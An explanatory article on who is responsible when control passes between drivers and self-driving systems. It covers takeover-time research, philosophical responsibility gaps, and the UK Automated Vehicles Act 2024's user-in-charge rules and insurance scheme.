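# Responsibility when control passes between people and automated systems

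## What is a handover of control, and what is a responsibility gap?

In a handover, control over a task passes from an automated system to a person, or from a person to the system. This happens when an aircraft's autopilot disconnects and the pilots have to fly by hand, when a self-driving car reaches a stretch of road that its software cannot manage, or when an AI agent (an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) stops to ask someone for permission. If harm occurs during a handover, it can be hard to tell who was in control at that moment, and therefore who should answer for the harm. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for the hardest cases, in which harm seems to call for someone to answer for it but nobody meets the usual conditions for being responsible.

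### Ten seconds on a motorway

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 70 miles an hour while the woman in the driving seat reads a book. Roadworks have closed a lane ahead. The car's automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives it without anyone controlling or monitoring it. Engineers designed it for ordinary motorway traffic, and it cannot steer through a temporary layout of cones. When the system detects the first warning signs, it issues a takeover request by sounding a chime, showing a message on the dashboard and vibrating the seat. She has ten seconds to take control, during which the car will travel a little over 300 metres.

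Ten seconds is a realistic allowance. In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), their recommendations for self-driving law in Great Britain, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission noted that research reviews suggest ten seconds may be adequate, though they saw no clear evidence yet of how long people need. The other timings in this example are invented, but the order of events is typical. She looks up at second two. She puts the book down, finds the wheel and turns it slightly at second four, and the automated system disengages. Those four seconds are her takeover time, the time from the request to her first deliberate control input. She still does not know that there is a lorry in the next lane. By second eight she has looked at the road, checked her mirrors and seen the lorry. She now has situation awareness, which means she knows what is around her, what it means and what is likely to happen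 next. The time budget ends at second ten, when the system can no longer cope.

So for about four seconds she is steering a car through traffic she does not yet understand. In *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?* (2017), Wintersberger, Green and Riener name the two ends of that interval. A driver has "sufficient" control once she is physically able to drive, and "full" control once her situation awareness is complete. They point out that most studies time only the return to sufficient control, which is much easier to measure. A two-degree turn of the wheel or a 5% press on a pedal can mark it, whereas researchers have to infer full control from signs such as mirror checks or steady steering. They also count the time a driver needs to stop what she was doing, which is short if she was reading a book and longer if she was eating a meal or had turned her seat away from the wheel.

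Legal responsibility can pass at a different moment again. Under the Law Commissions' proposals, the woman (the "user-in-charge" in UK law) becomes an ordinary driver when she takes control, at second four. If she had never looked up, criminal liability for the way the car drives would still pass to her when the period set by the request (a "transition demand" in UK law) ended, even though she was not steering.

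Even physical control can pass gradually. The software can slowly reduce its input, or the person and the software can steer together for a while, which engineers call shared control. In those cases, the moment of the handover depends on how one defines it.

If nobody takes over, the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means it reduces the danger as far as it can by itself in the circumstances. The remaining risk may still be considerable. The Law Commissions expected early self-driving cars to stop gradually in lane, and accepted that this might not be completely safe. A stationary car on a live motorway is a hazard to everyone behind it. A more capable system might be able to park at the side of the road.

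### Kinds of handover

The roadworks handover is unplanned, but a motorway feature also involves at least two planned handovers per trip, one after the car joins the motorway and one before it leaves. The exit is known miles in advance, so the system can give plenty of notice. However, Wintersberger and colleagues observe that a driver may ignore a warning that comes too early and pick her own moment.

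*Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) classifies handovers by who starts the change, who has control afterwards and whether the change is required or optional. It treats a handover started by the system as required, because the software is following a rule and has no preferences. A person can start one because she feels like driving or because she has noticed a fault that the system has missed, but relying on her to notice faults is a poor safeguard if she is reading.

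Control also passes from the driver to the automation, which Wintersberger and colleagues call "handback". Usually the driver switches the automation on. Occasionally the system takes control on its own, as when automatic emergency braking stops a car whose driver has failed to react. Future systems might do the same for a driver having a heart attack.

Lu and colleagues consider handovers more dangerous when one party starts the change and the other ends up in control, because the receiving party may not be ready. Examples include the roadworks case and a driver who switches the automation on in snow that it cannot handle. The second example matters for responsibility because if the car crashed a minute later, the software would be driving, but the driver would have made the decision that led to the crash.

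### Who watches the road, and who is the fallback?

Engineers commonly describe driving automation with a six-level scale from SAE International, a standards body. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for handovers. They differ in who watches the road and who provides the fallback when the automation reaches its limit.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the person must constantly watch the road and be ready to step in without warning. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, which covers features of this kind, leaves responsibility with the driver because these systems do not completely take over the driving task. At Level 3, as in the roadworks example, the system watches the road and the person must take over on request. At Level 4 the system both watches the road and provides the fallback within the conditions it was built for, so safety does not depend on anyone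 answering a request. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems only in 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

These levels set out what the person is supposed to do, while Lu and colleagues based their own scheme on what people actually do. The difference matters when somebody has to assign blame. A man reading his phone in a Level 2 car still has the duties of Level 2, but he is only as aware as someone at Level 3 and, unlike the woman with the book, may get no chime.

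### Control and knowledge

To be responsible for something is to be answerable for it. The usual conditions for responsibility are control and knowledge, and they go back to Aristotle. As *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) recounts, he held that people deserve praise or blame only for what they themselves cause and do knowingly. Ignorance is not always an excuse, because people can be negligent. If the woman had muffled the chime because it annoyed her, not hearing it would hardly excuse her.

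Moral and legal responsibility overlap but are not the same. Criminal law mostly follows moral fault, while civil law can make someone who did nothing wrong pay. In Great Britain, for instance, an insurer must compensate people harmed by a self-driving car without proof of fault, so an injured person may receive money for a crash that nobody is to blame for.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn disrupt the way people normally assign responsibility. On his account, a maker normally transfers control of a machine to its user through the operating manual. The manual specifies what the machine will do, so a user who follows it can predict the results and is responsible for them. If the machine does something else, the maker is responsible. In one of his examples, someone who burns the house down while using a candle properly is responsible for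 the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault.

A learning machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that teaches itself which terrain is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to do so, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gained on Mars. Matthias argues that for a growing class of machine actions, the traditional ways of assigning responsibility offend our sense of justice because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. He calls this the "responsibility gap".

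The motorway case fits this definition only in part. Learned software may have decided when to issue the request, but the trouble in those ten seconds would be much the same if the software were fixed and predictable. Matthias gives a simpler example that is closer to the motorway case. A technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle by remote control, with a sandstorm blocking the view and radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible for this loss and that society bears the cost. The technician, like the woman with the book, had the controls but lacked the time and the view to use them well. Unlike the radio delay, though, the ten-second limit was somebody's choice.

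Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) describe this problem in road traffic in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*. They argue that accident analyses show a person may be able to work a vehicle's controls and still have no meaningful control in an emergency. They cite takeover times from 2 to 26 seconds. They call responsibility "nominal" when a manufacturer or the law assigns it to someone who could not reasonably have carried it out.

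### Four gaps

"Responsibility" has several meanings, and a failed handover can leave a gap in one sense but not another. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. They also argue that systems that do not learn can produce these gaps, so their scheme fits handovers better than Matthias's definition does.

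Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, and it depends on intention, knowledge or control. Suppose the woman swerves away from the cones at second five and hits the lorry. A careful driver might have done no better with so little time. The carmaker tested the system thoroughly, another firm supplied the vision software, and the road crew followed its own rules when it moved the cones an hour earlier. If each of them has a good excuse, there is a culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that this is partly an old problem, familiar from large bureaucracies as "the problem of many hands". They worry that people who can regularly escape blame will take less care. They also cite the philosopher John Danaher's point that such gaps may feed a desire for a scapegoat.

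Moral accountability is less threatening. It is the ordinary duty to explain oneself to other people, whether or not they mean to blame anyone. The lorry driver might want to know why the car's request came so late. The woman doesn't know, and the engineers may not either, if the decision came from a neural network whose workings they cannot interpret.

Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question them. Here, a parliamentary committee might ask the regulator that authorised the car why ten seconds was enough. If the officials can only cite test data that the manufacturer will not release, the public gets no real answer.

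Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote certain shared goals, and a gap in it can exist long before any crash. A product manager at the carmaker may believe that the company's job ends when the chime sounds. One of the engineers may know that ten seconds is tight for some drivers but lack the authority to delay the launch. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count both as gaps, the first in awareness of a duty and the second in the capacity to act on it.

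Closing one of these gaps may leave the others open. For example, the insurer can pay the lorry driver in full while nobody explains why the request came late, and the regulator can publish every test result without making anyone culpable.

Scholars disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist. Matthias and the philosopher Robert Sparrow hold that blaming anyone would be unjustified if a self-driving car hit someone, a view that *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats as an open question. Others reply that bridges sometimes collapse through nobody's fault, and that society accepts this when the builders took every reasonable precaution. Part of the disagreement over handovers is about what a person can do in the seconds available, which experiments can measure.

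## Who is responsible at each moment under the UK user-in-charge rules?

Lawmakers have to decide who is responsible during a handover before researchers have settled how much a person can do in ten seconds. Parliament did so for Great Britain in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. As the Law Commissions had proposed, the person in the driving seat becomes criminally liable for how the car drives when she takes control or when the time allowed by the transition demand (the "transition period") runs out, whichever comes first. The Act also gives her some protection if the trouble began while the car was driving itself.

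The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it is not yet in force. For now, readers have to interpret it from its wording and the Law Commissions' 2022 recommendations, on which the government based it.

### The self-driving test and the company behind the car

The rules cover only vehicles that the Secretary of State for Transport has authorised, and a vehicle must first pass the self-driving test in section 1. It must be designed or adapted with a feature that lets it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls its motion and nobody is watching it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The test is specific to places and conditions, so a car might pass for motorways but not for town centres.

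A car drives "safely" if it meets "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" if the risk that it will commit a traffic infraction is acceptably low. An authorised car may therefore break the speed limit occasionally. Under section 2, a statement of safety principles will guide the Secretary of State's judgement, and it must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. In the Law Commissions' consultation, 22 of 89 respondents favoured the careful and competent standard, while 24 preferred the lower standard of being safer than the average driver, an average that includes drunk, drowsy and disqualified drivers.

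Section 6 requires every authorised vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity, which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The entity might be the carmaker, the software developer or a joint venture between them. It must be competent, of good repute and financially sound. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that, to be financially sound, the entity needs enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life and to pay any penalties. A public register will record the entity's name, so the regulator would know whom to approach even if one firm built the car and another supplied its vision software.

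### Why the user may ignore everything except the demand

These cars sometimes need a person to take over, but that person is allowed to stop watching the road. The Law Commissions reconciled the two by distinguishing monitoring from receptivity, using an example from SAE International. A person can be receptive to a fire alarm or a ringing telephone, becoming aware of it when it sounds, without having monitored it. Similarly, the user-in-charge must be able to notice a transition demand but does not have to look out for reasons one might be needed.

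This distinction is based on research into human attention. People find it harder to watch a task passively than to take part in it, and once their minds have wandered they have little ability to respond to an imminent collision. The Law Commissions concluded that "humans either pay attention or they do not". If the law allows someone to divert her attention, it cannot then hold her accountable for failing to notice a problem.

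The Law Commissions had "grave reservations" about rules under which users would have to notice some events for themselves. Under SAE's Level 3, the person need not watch the road but should still respond to an evident vehicle failure, such as a burst tyre that makes the car handle badly. Others suggested that users should react to "obvious circumstances" or to emergency vehicles, and some countries have adopted rules of this kind. But even fully attentive drivers often cope badly with a burst tyre because they panic and brake hard, and 612 people died in the United States in 2019 in incidents involving blow-outs. Someone who has just looked up from a book is unlikely to do better. Users might also not hear a siren because they are deaf or listening to loud music.

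The Law Commissions also worried that a list of events the user must notice could easily become a list of whatever the software cannot handle, whether or not a distracted person could handle it either. Manufacturers could then use the list to blame users for the automated system's failures. The Law Commissions therefore recommended that a car should count as self-driving only if it is safe enough when the user responds to nothing except a clear and timely transition demand. If the software cannot cope with floods or ambulances, it has to recognise them and issue a transition demand.

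The user-in-charge rules fall between SAE Levels 3 and 4. They require more of the car than Level 3, because the user does not have to notice a burst tyre, and less than Level 4, because the safety case can rely partly on the user responding to a transition demand.

Most respondents agreed, although the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders warned against taking the principle too far. A small fire inside the car, it said, might not affect the automated driving system, but any sensible occupant would deal with it. The Law Commissions accepted the example but replied that putting out a fire is not driving, so the principle still holds. Other respondents raised the opposite objection, that a car that needs a person to respond to it is not really driving itself unless it can also reach a safe stop on its own.

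### What the car owes the user during a transition demand

Where a car must be able to issue transition demands, section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* obliges the Secretary of State to impose requirements designed to secure five safeguards:

- Anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities.
- The transition period gives her enough time to prepare to take control and then to take it.
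- The car continues to drive itself, safely and legally, throughout the period.
- A further alert tells her when the period has ended.
- The car deals safely with the situation if she has not taken over by then.

The minister has a duty to secure these safeguards, but only as far as he or she considers reasonably practicable. The Act does not fix the length of the period, and regulations will set out the details. The first safeguard will probably require more than a sound. The Law Commissions wanted every demand to include a vibration as well as sound and light, because about one person in six has a hearing impairment and can still legally drive a car.

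The third safeguard matters most for assigning responsibility. A transition demand is a warning that the car will soon need a driver, and the automated driving system must keep driving until the user-in-charge takes control or the time allowed runs out.

### The immunity and its exceptions

Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, sets out the legal position of the person in the seat. Under section 46, she is the user-in-charge if she is in an authorised vehicle with a suitable feature engaged, and is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. Section 49 treats her as the driver for the purposes of any enactment, which keeps a driver's ordinary duties in place without listing them again. Section 47 then removes a large part of her liability by providing that she commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven", which covers speeding,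 running a red light, and careless or dangerous driving.

The law firm DAC Beachcroft gave the Law Commissions two reasons for such an immunity. It said that it would be wrong to hold someone accountable for a vehicle they were not controlling, and that users who feared prosecution would feel obliged to watch the road, which would defeat the purpose of the technology.

Section 48 contains four exceptions to the user-in-charge's immunity. The main one applies once the transition period has ended, provided that the car issued its demand to take over in accordance with the authorisation requirements. If the car never gave a required vibration, for example, the user could argue that the immunity had not ended. The user also keeps the immunity if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with a user who has not taken over.

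Under the second exception, she can be liable for where the car is standing if she chooses to get out and leave it there. Under the third, she can be liable for driving on a toll road without paying. The fourth, for tampering, applies if the feature is running outside its authorised locations and circumstances because she deliberately interfered with the car's equipment, or because someone else did and she knows it. The Law Commissions imagined a user who blows a hairdryer on a temperature sensor so that a system designed not to run in freezing weather will run anyway.

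They considered and rejected a broader exception for anyone who engages the system in the wrong conditions. It would have given manufacturers a reason to write ever longer terms of use, and left users to decide whether the rain was moderate or heavy. They argued that it is better to build a car whose system will not switch on in rain it cannot handle.

### One handover, second by second

Suppose the car does 80 miles an hour in a 70 zone, and a minute later it issues a transition demand with a ten-second transition period. Five seconds into that period, while the woman is still putting her book away, the car hits another vehicle. In another version of the trip, that collision doesn't happen, but she takes the wheel seven seconds into the period and hits a car one second later.

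She is not guilty of speeding, because she was the user-in-charge at the time and section 47(2) protects her. Nobody else is guilty of it in her place. The matter goes to the regulator instead. Section 8(4)(b) allows the Secretary of State to vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation without the entity's agreement if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction. The Department for Transport explains that the government can also fine the entity, order it to comply with its requirements or order it to provide redress. The entity can also be prosecuted, but for misleading regulators about safety or ignoring a statutory notice rather than for the speeding itself.

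The answer is the same for the collision at second five, even though the car had already told her to take over. Section 48(1) removes her immunity only after the transition period has ended, and five seconds remained. If the car was at fault, the third safeguard requires the entity to explain to the regulator why the car was not driving safely during that period.

This assumes that she was in the driving seat. If she had climbed into the back, she would no longer have been in a position to control the car, so she would not have been a user-in-charge and section 47(2) would not have covered her. Section 49(3) would still have treated her as the driver. She might also have committed the new section 53 offence of using a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the vehicle causes a death while someone is using it this way.

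The collision at second eight is harder. Once she takes the wheel she is controlling the car, so she is no longer the user-in-charge and section 47(2) does not protect her. Section 47(3) may protect her if the offence results from something the car did while she was still the user-in-charge, unless her own poor driving after the takeover also contributed. The standard is what a court could reasonably expect of "a careful and competent driver in the circumstances". If the car had drifted towards the next lane at second six and she grabbed the wheel too late to stop it, she has committed no offence. If the car was holding its lane and she pulled the wheel over without looking, she is liable like any other driver, perhaps for careless driving. If the car drifted and she then made things worse by swerving in a way that no careful driver would, she loses the protection even though the car's error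 came first, because of the word "also" in section 47(3)(b).

The exact moment of takeover therefore matters a good deal legally, and a person could take over by accident, for example by knocking the wheel with a knee. The Law Commissions wanted safeguards against this, such as a check that the person is looking at the road before the car accepts her steering.

### The wrong-way street

The Law Commissions developed the protection in section 47(3) from an example. A self-driving car mistakenly turns the wrong way into a one-way street, and the user-in-charge takes over but cannot avoid a collision. Even without a collision, she would commit an offence as soon as she took the wheel, however well she drove, because she would be driving the wrong way down a one-way street.

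Their first proposal was a defence for a driver who could show that, given what the automated system had done, a competent and careful driver "could not have avoided the offence". Three-quarters of the respondents supported the principle of a defence, but several thought this version would be too hard to meet. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, pointed out that acceptable driving skill covers a range and that even a careful driver's performance varies. Almost any collision looks avoidable if the hypothetical driver is skilled enough. Connected Places Catapult, a transport innovation body, described a driver who looks up from some other activity, sees that she is about to crash and grabs the wheel. Even doing her best, she may respond worse than someone who had been driving all along, and the threat of prosecution will not make her react faster.

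The Law Commissions agreed and changed the test. A court should consider what one could reasonably expect of a competent and careful driver in all the circumstances, rather than what such a driver could possibly have achieved. In the one-way street, a superb driver might have spotted a gap between two parked cars and steered into it, and a prosecutor could have relied on that under the original test. The woman is not liable under the revised test if a careful driver who had just taken over might reasonably have missed the gap.

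The Act adopts the second version and goes a little further than the recommendation, which covered only offences "in the period immediately following a handover". Section 47(3) has no time limit and depends instead on whether the offence results from something the car did. In 2025 the Department for Transport summarised the provision as covering cases where careful and competent driving "could not have avoided the offence". That is close to the wording the Law Commissions had abandoned, but the courts will apply the words of the Act.

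The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers gave another reason to make the protection generous. A user who tries to correct her car when it goes the wrong way becomes a driver, but if she sits still she keeps full immunity until the transition period ends. Treating her harshly for trying would discourage interventions that might prevent a crash.

### Who has to prove what

Under section 51, a defendant who relies on the immunity in criminal proceedings must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time in question and that the exception for an expired transition period does not apply. In English criminal law, a defendant who has to prove something normally needs to show only that it is more likely than not.

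The burden is lighter if she argues that the period had ended but the car then failed to deal safely with the situation. She has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Section 51 does not cover the quality of her driving after a takeover, so who has to prove that will depend on the general rules of evidence.

Much of the proof will come from data the car records. In the trip above, a court would need to know whether the collision happened before or after she touched the wheel, and witnesses are unlikely to be accurate to the second. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping already requires a time stamp whenever the system switches on or off, issues a transition demand or detects a collision. The Law Commissions recommended recording the location as well and keeping the data for 39 months, to cover the usual three-year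 limit for bringing a claim plus three months to find the records. The files are small, at around 5,000 stamps a year. The Department for Transport expects future cars to also record when a person brakes, accelerates or steers while the car is driving itself.

When the Law Commissions reported, no rule specified which collisions a car must be able to detect, and the Commissions expected early systems to miss some collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. A car's log might then show who was in control at every second but not that the car had hit anyone.

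### What stays with the user throughout

Because section 49 treats the user-in-charge as a driver, she must be fit and qualified to drive even if she never expects to do so. She needs a valid licence and adequate eyesight, and cannot be disqualified or over the limit for alcohol or drugs, so she cannot rely on the car to drive her home after drinking too much. She must also make sure that the car is insured and roadworthy and that any children are wearing seat belts.

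According to the Department for Transport, the user-in-charge must stay awake and remain in the driving seat. She may use the car's built-in screen, which will switch off when a transition demand begins, but not a handheld phone. The Law Commissions recommended starting cautiously because nobody yet knew how users would react to transition demands. Ministers can relax the restrictions later through regulations.

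Some duties lie on the border between driving and everything else. The Law Commissions divided them as follows:

| Matter | Part of the driving | Stays with the user-in-charge |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Choosing a lane, keeping out of bus lanes and closed roads | Choosing the roads, paying tolls and congestion charges |
| After a collision | Stopping | Exchanging details, reporting to the police |
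| Stopping places | Where the car stops by itself during the trip | Where she leaves it parked |

A user who does not know that her car has hit something would have a defence to a charge of failing to report the collision, as drivers do now.

Section 54 creates a separate offence of using an automated vehicle in a dangerous state, which covers badly secured loads. It applies if the danger would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when the feature was engaged. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if somebody dies. The separate offence was needed because setting off with an unsafe load can itself be a driving offence. In a 1986 case, a driver set off with a badly secured load on his trailer, and it fell off and killed a pedestrian. The court convicted him of causing death by reckless driving, although nothing was wrong with his steering or speed. The Law Commissions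 wanted to give users-in-charge a simple assurance that they could not be guilty of dangerous driving while the car drove itself, but they also wanted someone who set off with a loose load to face the same penalties as before.

### How victims are paid

An injured person can be compensated before these questions are answered. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, compensation comes under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, whose insurance provisions have been in force since 21 April 2021.

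After an ordinary crash, the victim has to show that a driver was negligent, and the driver's insurer then covers the driver's liability. Section 2 of the 2018 Act removes the need to prove fault by making the insurer directly liable if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The same policy must cover both the person's driving and the car's, so that two insurers do not end up disputing who was in control. If the victim was partly to blame, the court can reduce the payment.

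If the car caused the collision at second five, the insurer would pay the people in the other vehicle and would also pay the woman for her own injuries. At second eight, she is driving. Her insurer would still cover her liability to other people, but the Department for Transport notes that a driver who causes a crash cannot claim for her own injuries unless she has bought cover beyond the compulsory insurance. She could argue that the car had already caused the accident before she took the wheel. The 2018 Act does not define causation, and the Law Commissions decided to leave such questions to the courts until there were real cases to learn from.

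The insurer can refuse to pay the person in charge if the accident happened wholly because she negligently let the car drive itself when that was inappropriate. A policy can also exclude cover for an insured person's own injuries if she failed to install an update she knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

After paying the victim, the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as another driver or the manufacturer. Claims against manufacturers may be difficult because it is unclear how far the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the main product liability statute, applies to software delivered over the air, and because it could be hard to show that an opaque algorithm was defective. Any such dispute would be between the insurer and the manufacturer, after the victim has been compensated.

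The scheme has a gap for uninsured automated vehicles. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured drivers, can pay only where there is a claim against a driver, and an automated vehicle may not have one. The Law Commissions recommended closing this gap before any car is authorised. The Department for Transport reported in its 2025 paper that the government was working on a solution with the Bureau.

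### What is in force

As of the latest consultation, in 2026, nobody in Great Britain could yet be a user-in-charge. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* labels both the user-in-charge chapter and Part 1, on authorisation, "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau's *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation* (2026) explains that almost all of the Act depends on secondary legislation, the detailed regulations that ministers make under it.

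Section 2(10) also bars the Secretary of State from authorising any vehicle until the statement of safety principles takes effect, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement first. The government opened its *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June. The draft covers areas including vehicle control, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), published on 10 September, the industry body ITS UK called the principles, still in draft, a strong and sensible foundation.

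The rules on transition demands are being developed separately. The Department for Transport collected evidence on them and the rest of the framework from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026. A Welsh Government notice in June 2026 listed the responses as still under review. The trade publication GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework* reported that a consultation on the drafted framework would follow in the second half of 2026. The overall target is to have the secondary legislation by the second half of 2027, according to the department's June 2025 *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

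Several of the choices that matter most for handovers were therefore still undecided during the consultation. The Department for Transport asked whether the law should set a minimum transition period and whether users-in-charge need special training. It also asked for evidence on how safely people can resume control after they stop paying attention to the road.

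## How quickly and how well do people take back control of a car?

There is plenty of evidence on how people resume control of a car, nearly all of it from driving simulators. On average, participants first steer or brake a little under three seconds after a takeover request, faster than the woman with the book. This average is a poor guide to safety because a driver can start steering before she understands the traffic around her, and because crashes are most likely among unusually slow drivers, about whom researchers know much less.

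### A typical experiment

The participant sits in a simulator, which can be anything from a desktop screen with gaming pedals to a full car body on a moving platform. After a practice drive, she switches on the automation and starts another task, such as reading, watching a film or playing Tetris. Many researchers use the n-back task, a standard memory exercise in which she hears a series of numbers and has to recall the one that came a set number of places earlier.

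*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a fairly standard design. The simulated car drives itself at 100 km/h along a two-lane motorway while the participant does the n-back task. Between 30 and 60 seconds later, when the car is seven seconds away from a crash ahead, the system issues a takeover request, and the participant has to drop the task at once and take control. The experiment combines three levels of traffic with three versions of the task, so each participant faces nine situations.

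At that speed, the car travels about 194 metres in the seven-second time budget. If her takeover time is three seconds, she has four seconds and about 110 metres left to avoid the crash.

Researchers then judge how well she drives. They may record whether she crashes, how hard she brakes or steers, and whether she drifts out of her lane. Another common measure is time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car that is 40 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. The lowest value during the takeover shows how close she came to hitting the vehicle ahead.

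There is no agreed standard for a good takeover. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found 38 indicators, some of which conflict. For example, a driver who brakes abruptly can score well on time to collision, but the braking is unpleasant for her and may surprise whoever is behind. Few simulator studies report crashes. In those that do, the crash rate ranges from zero to 60%, depending on how much time the driver had to take over and what she was doing beforehand.

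### What a hand on the wheel shows

Liang and colleagues count a takeover as starting when the driver turns the wheel two degrees or presses the brake 10%, because they wanted to capture her first conscious input rather than the reflex of reaching for the wheel. But such a small movement is weak evidence of what she knows about the road.

Drivers may spend much of the takeover time moving their arms. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people took longer to move their arms from what they had been doing to the controls than to notice and process the request. Someone whose hands are already near the wheel can therefore have a short takeover time without having looked in a mirror.

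A British study found a similar mismatch among people using their phones. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge*, published in January 2025, investigated which activities people can safely do in a self-driving car if they have ten seconds to respond to a transition demand. According to the report, drivers quickly regain basic perception of their surroundings, but need longer to interpret road signs or work out how current events will affect the road ahead. IOTA's *DfT concern over 10-second rule for all-lane keeping systems* (2025) reports that phone users took manual control sooner, but often kept using the phone as they started to drive and may not have fully understood what they had to do. Measuring only takeover time might have made phone use look like one of the safer activities.

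Quick responses can also be a sign of trouble. Zhang and colleagues point to several experiments in which people with little time or a heavy mental workload responded fast but braked hard or steered sharply. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) explain in *Automation Aftereffects* that a driver who is slow to switch off the automation may still drive well if she then responds promptly and appropriately. She has less room for error, though, because she has used more of the available time.

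### How long people take

The most detailed synthesis of takeover times is still the 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which reported 520 average takeover times for different experimental conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The range is so wide partly because the tasks differed. People at the fast end only had to brake when they saw a prominent red stop sign, while those at the slow end had a 60-second countdown.

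Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment, which gives the best evidence of cause and effect because everything else stays the same. They also looked for correlations across all the studies, then combined both approaches in one statistical model. The table gives some of the differences they found within experiments.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
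| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device instead of having both hands free | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no other activity | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | 0.49 s slower |
| Hands-free visual activity instead of no activity | 0.29 s slower |
| Request that the driver can anticipate | 0.54 s faster |
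| Takeover request instead of no request | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, other traffic, anticipation and the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain than the others. The strong effects of urgency and handheld devices appeared in all three analyses.

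Reading a book combines two of these disadvantages, since the driver is looking away from the road and holding something. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, found that activities that occupied the eyes and the mind lengthened takeover time, and that those that also occupied the hands lengthened it more.

The phone users in the British study seem to contradict this, because they took over sooner. They may have started driving before they had put the phone away, which would shorten the measured time and make the driving worse.

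Age has little effect on how quickly people take back control. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) reported an average difference of only about a tenth of a second when experimenters compared younger and older groups directly. Some of these experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers react more slowly but compensate by being more cautious and getting less absorbed in other activities. They recommend testing people over 80, whom researchers have rarely studied.

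In conditions where drivers take longer on average to take back control, their takeover times also tend to vary more. The correlation between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

### Why people take longer when they have longer

Giving drivers more time to take over makes them slower to do so. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that the psychologist Heikki Summala drew for ordinary braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they are motivated to. A driver with only two seconds grabs the wheel. A driver with 15 seconds can finish her sentence, move her seat forward and check her mirrors first, and she is probably safer for doing so.

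Another reason short time budgets produce short average takeover times is that the slowest people drop out of the data. If a car reaches an obstacle after five seconds, nobody in that experiment can record a takeover time of eight seconds. Zhang and colleagues note that some participants never reacted, and that the reported averages leave them out.

The effect of the budget levels off fairly soon. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues summarise, average takeover times were 2.07 seconds with a budget of three seconds, 2.98 with seven, 3.47 with 11 and 3.08 with 15. Most of the extra time went into what Liang and colleagues call the takeover buffer:

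Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time a driver has left, after her first input, to understand the situation and deal with it. In the experiments for which Liang and colleagues could calculate it, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. On these figures, more than two-thirds of a recommended budget comes after the driver's first input, which is when most experimenters stop timing.

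Researchers have recommended time budgets of between five and 15 seconds, but those recommendations depend heavily on which budgets they tested. Liang and colleagues list nine studies that compared several budgets, and in six of them the recommended budget was the longest one tested. A team that tests only four and seven seconds, for example, can't tell whether 12 would be better than seven.

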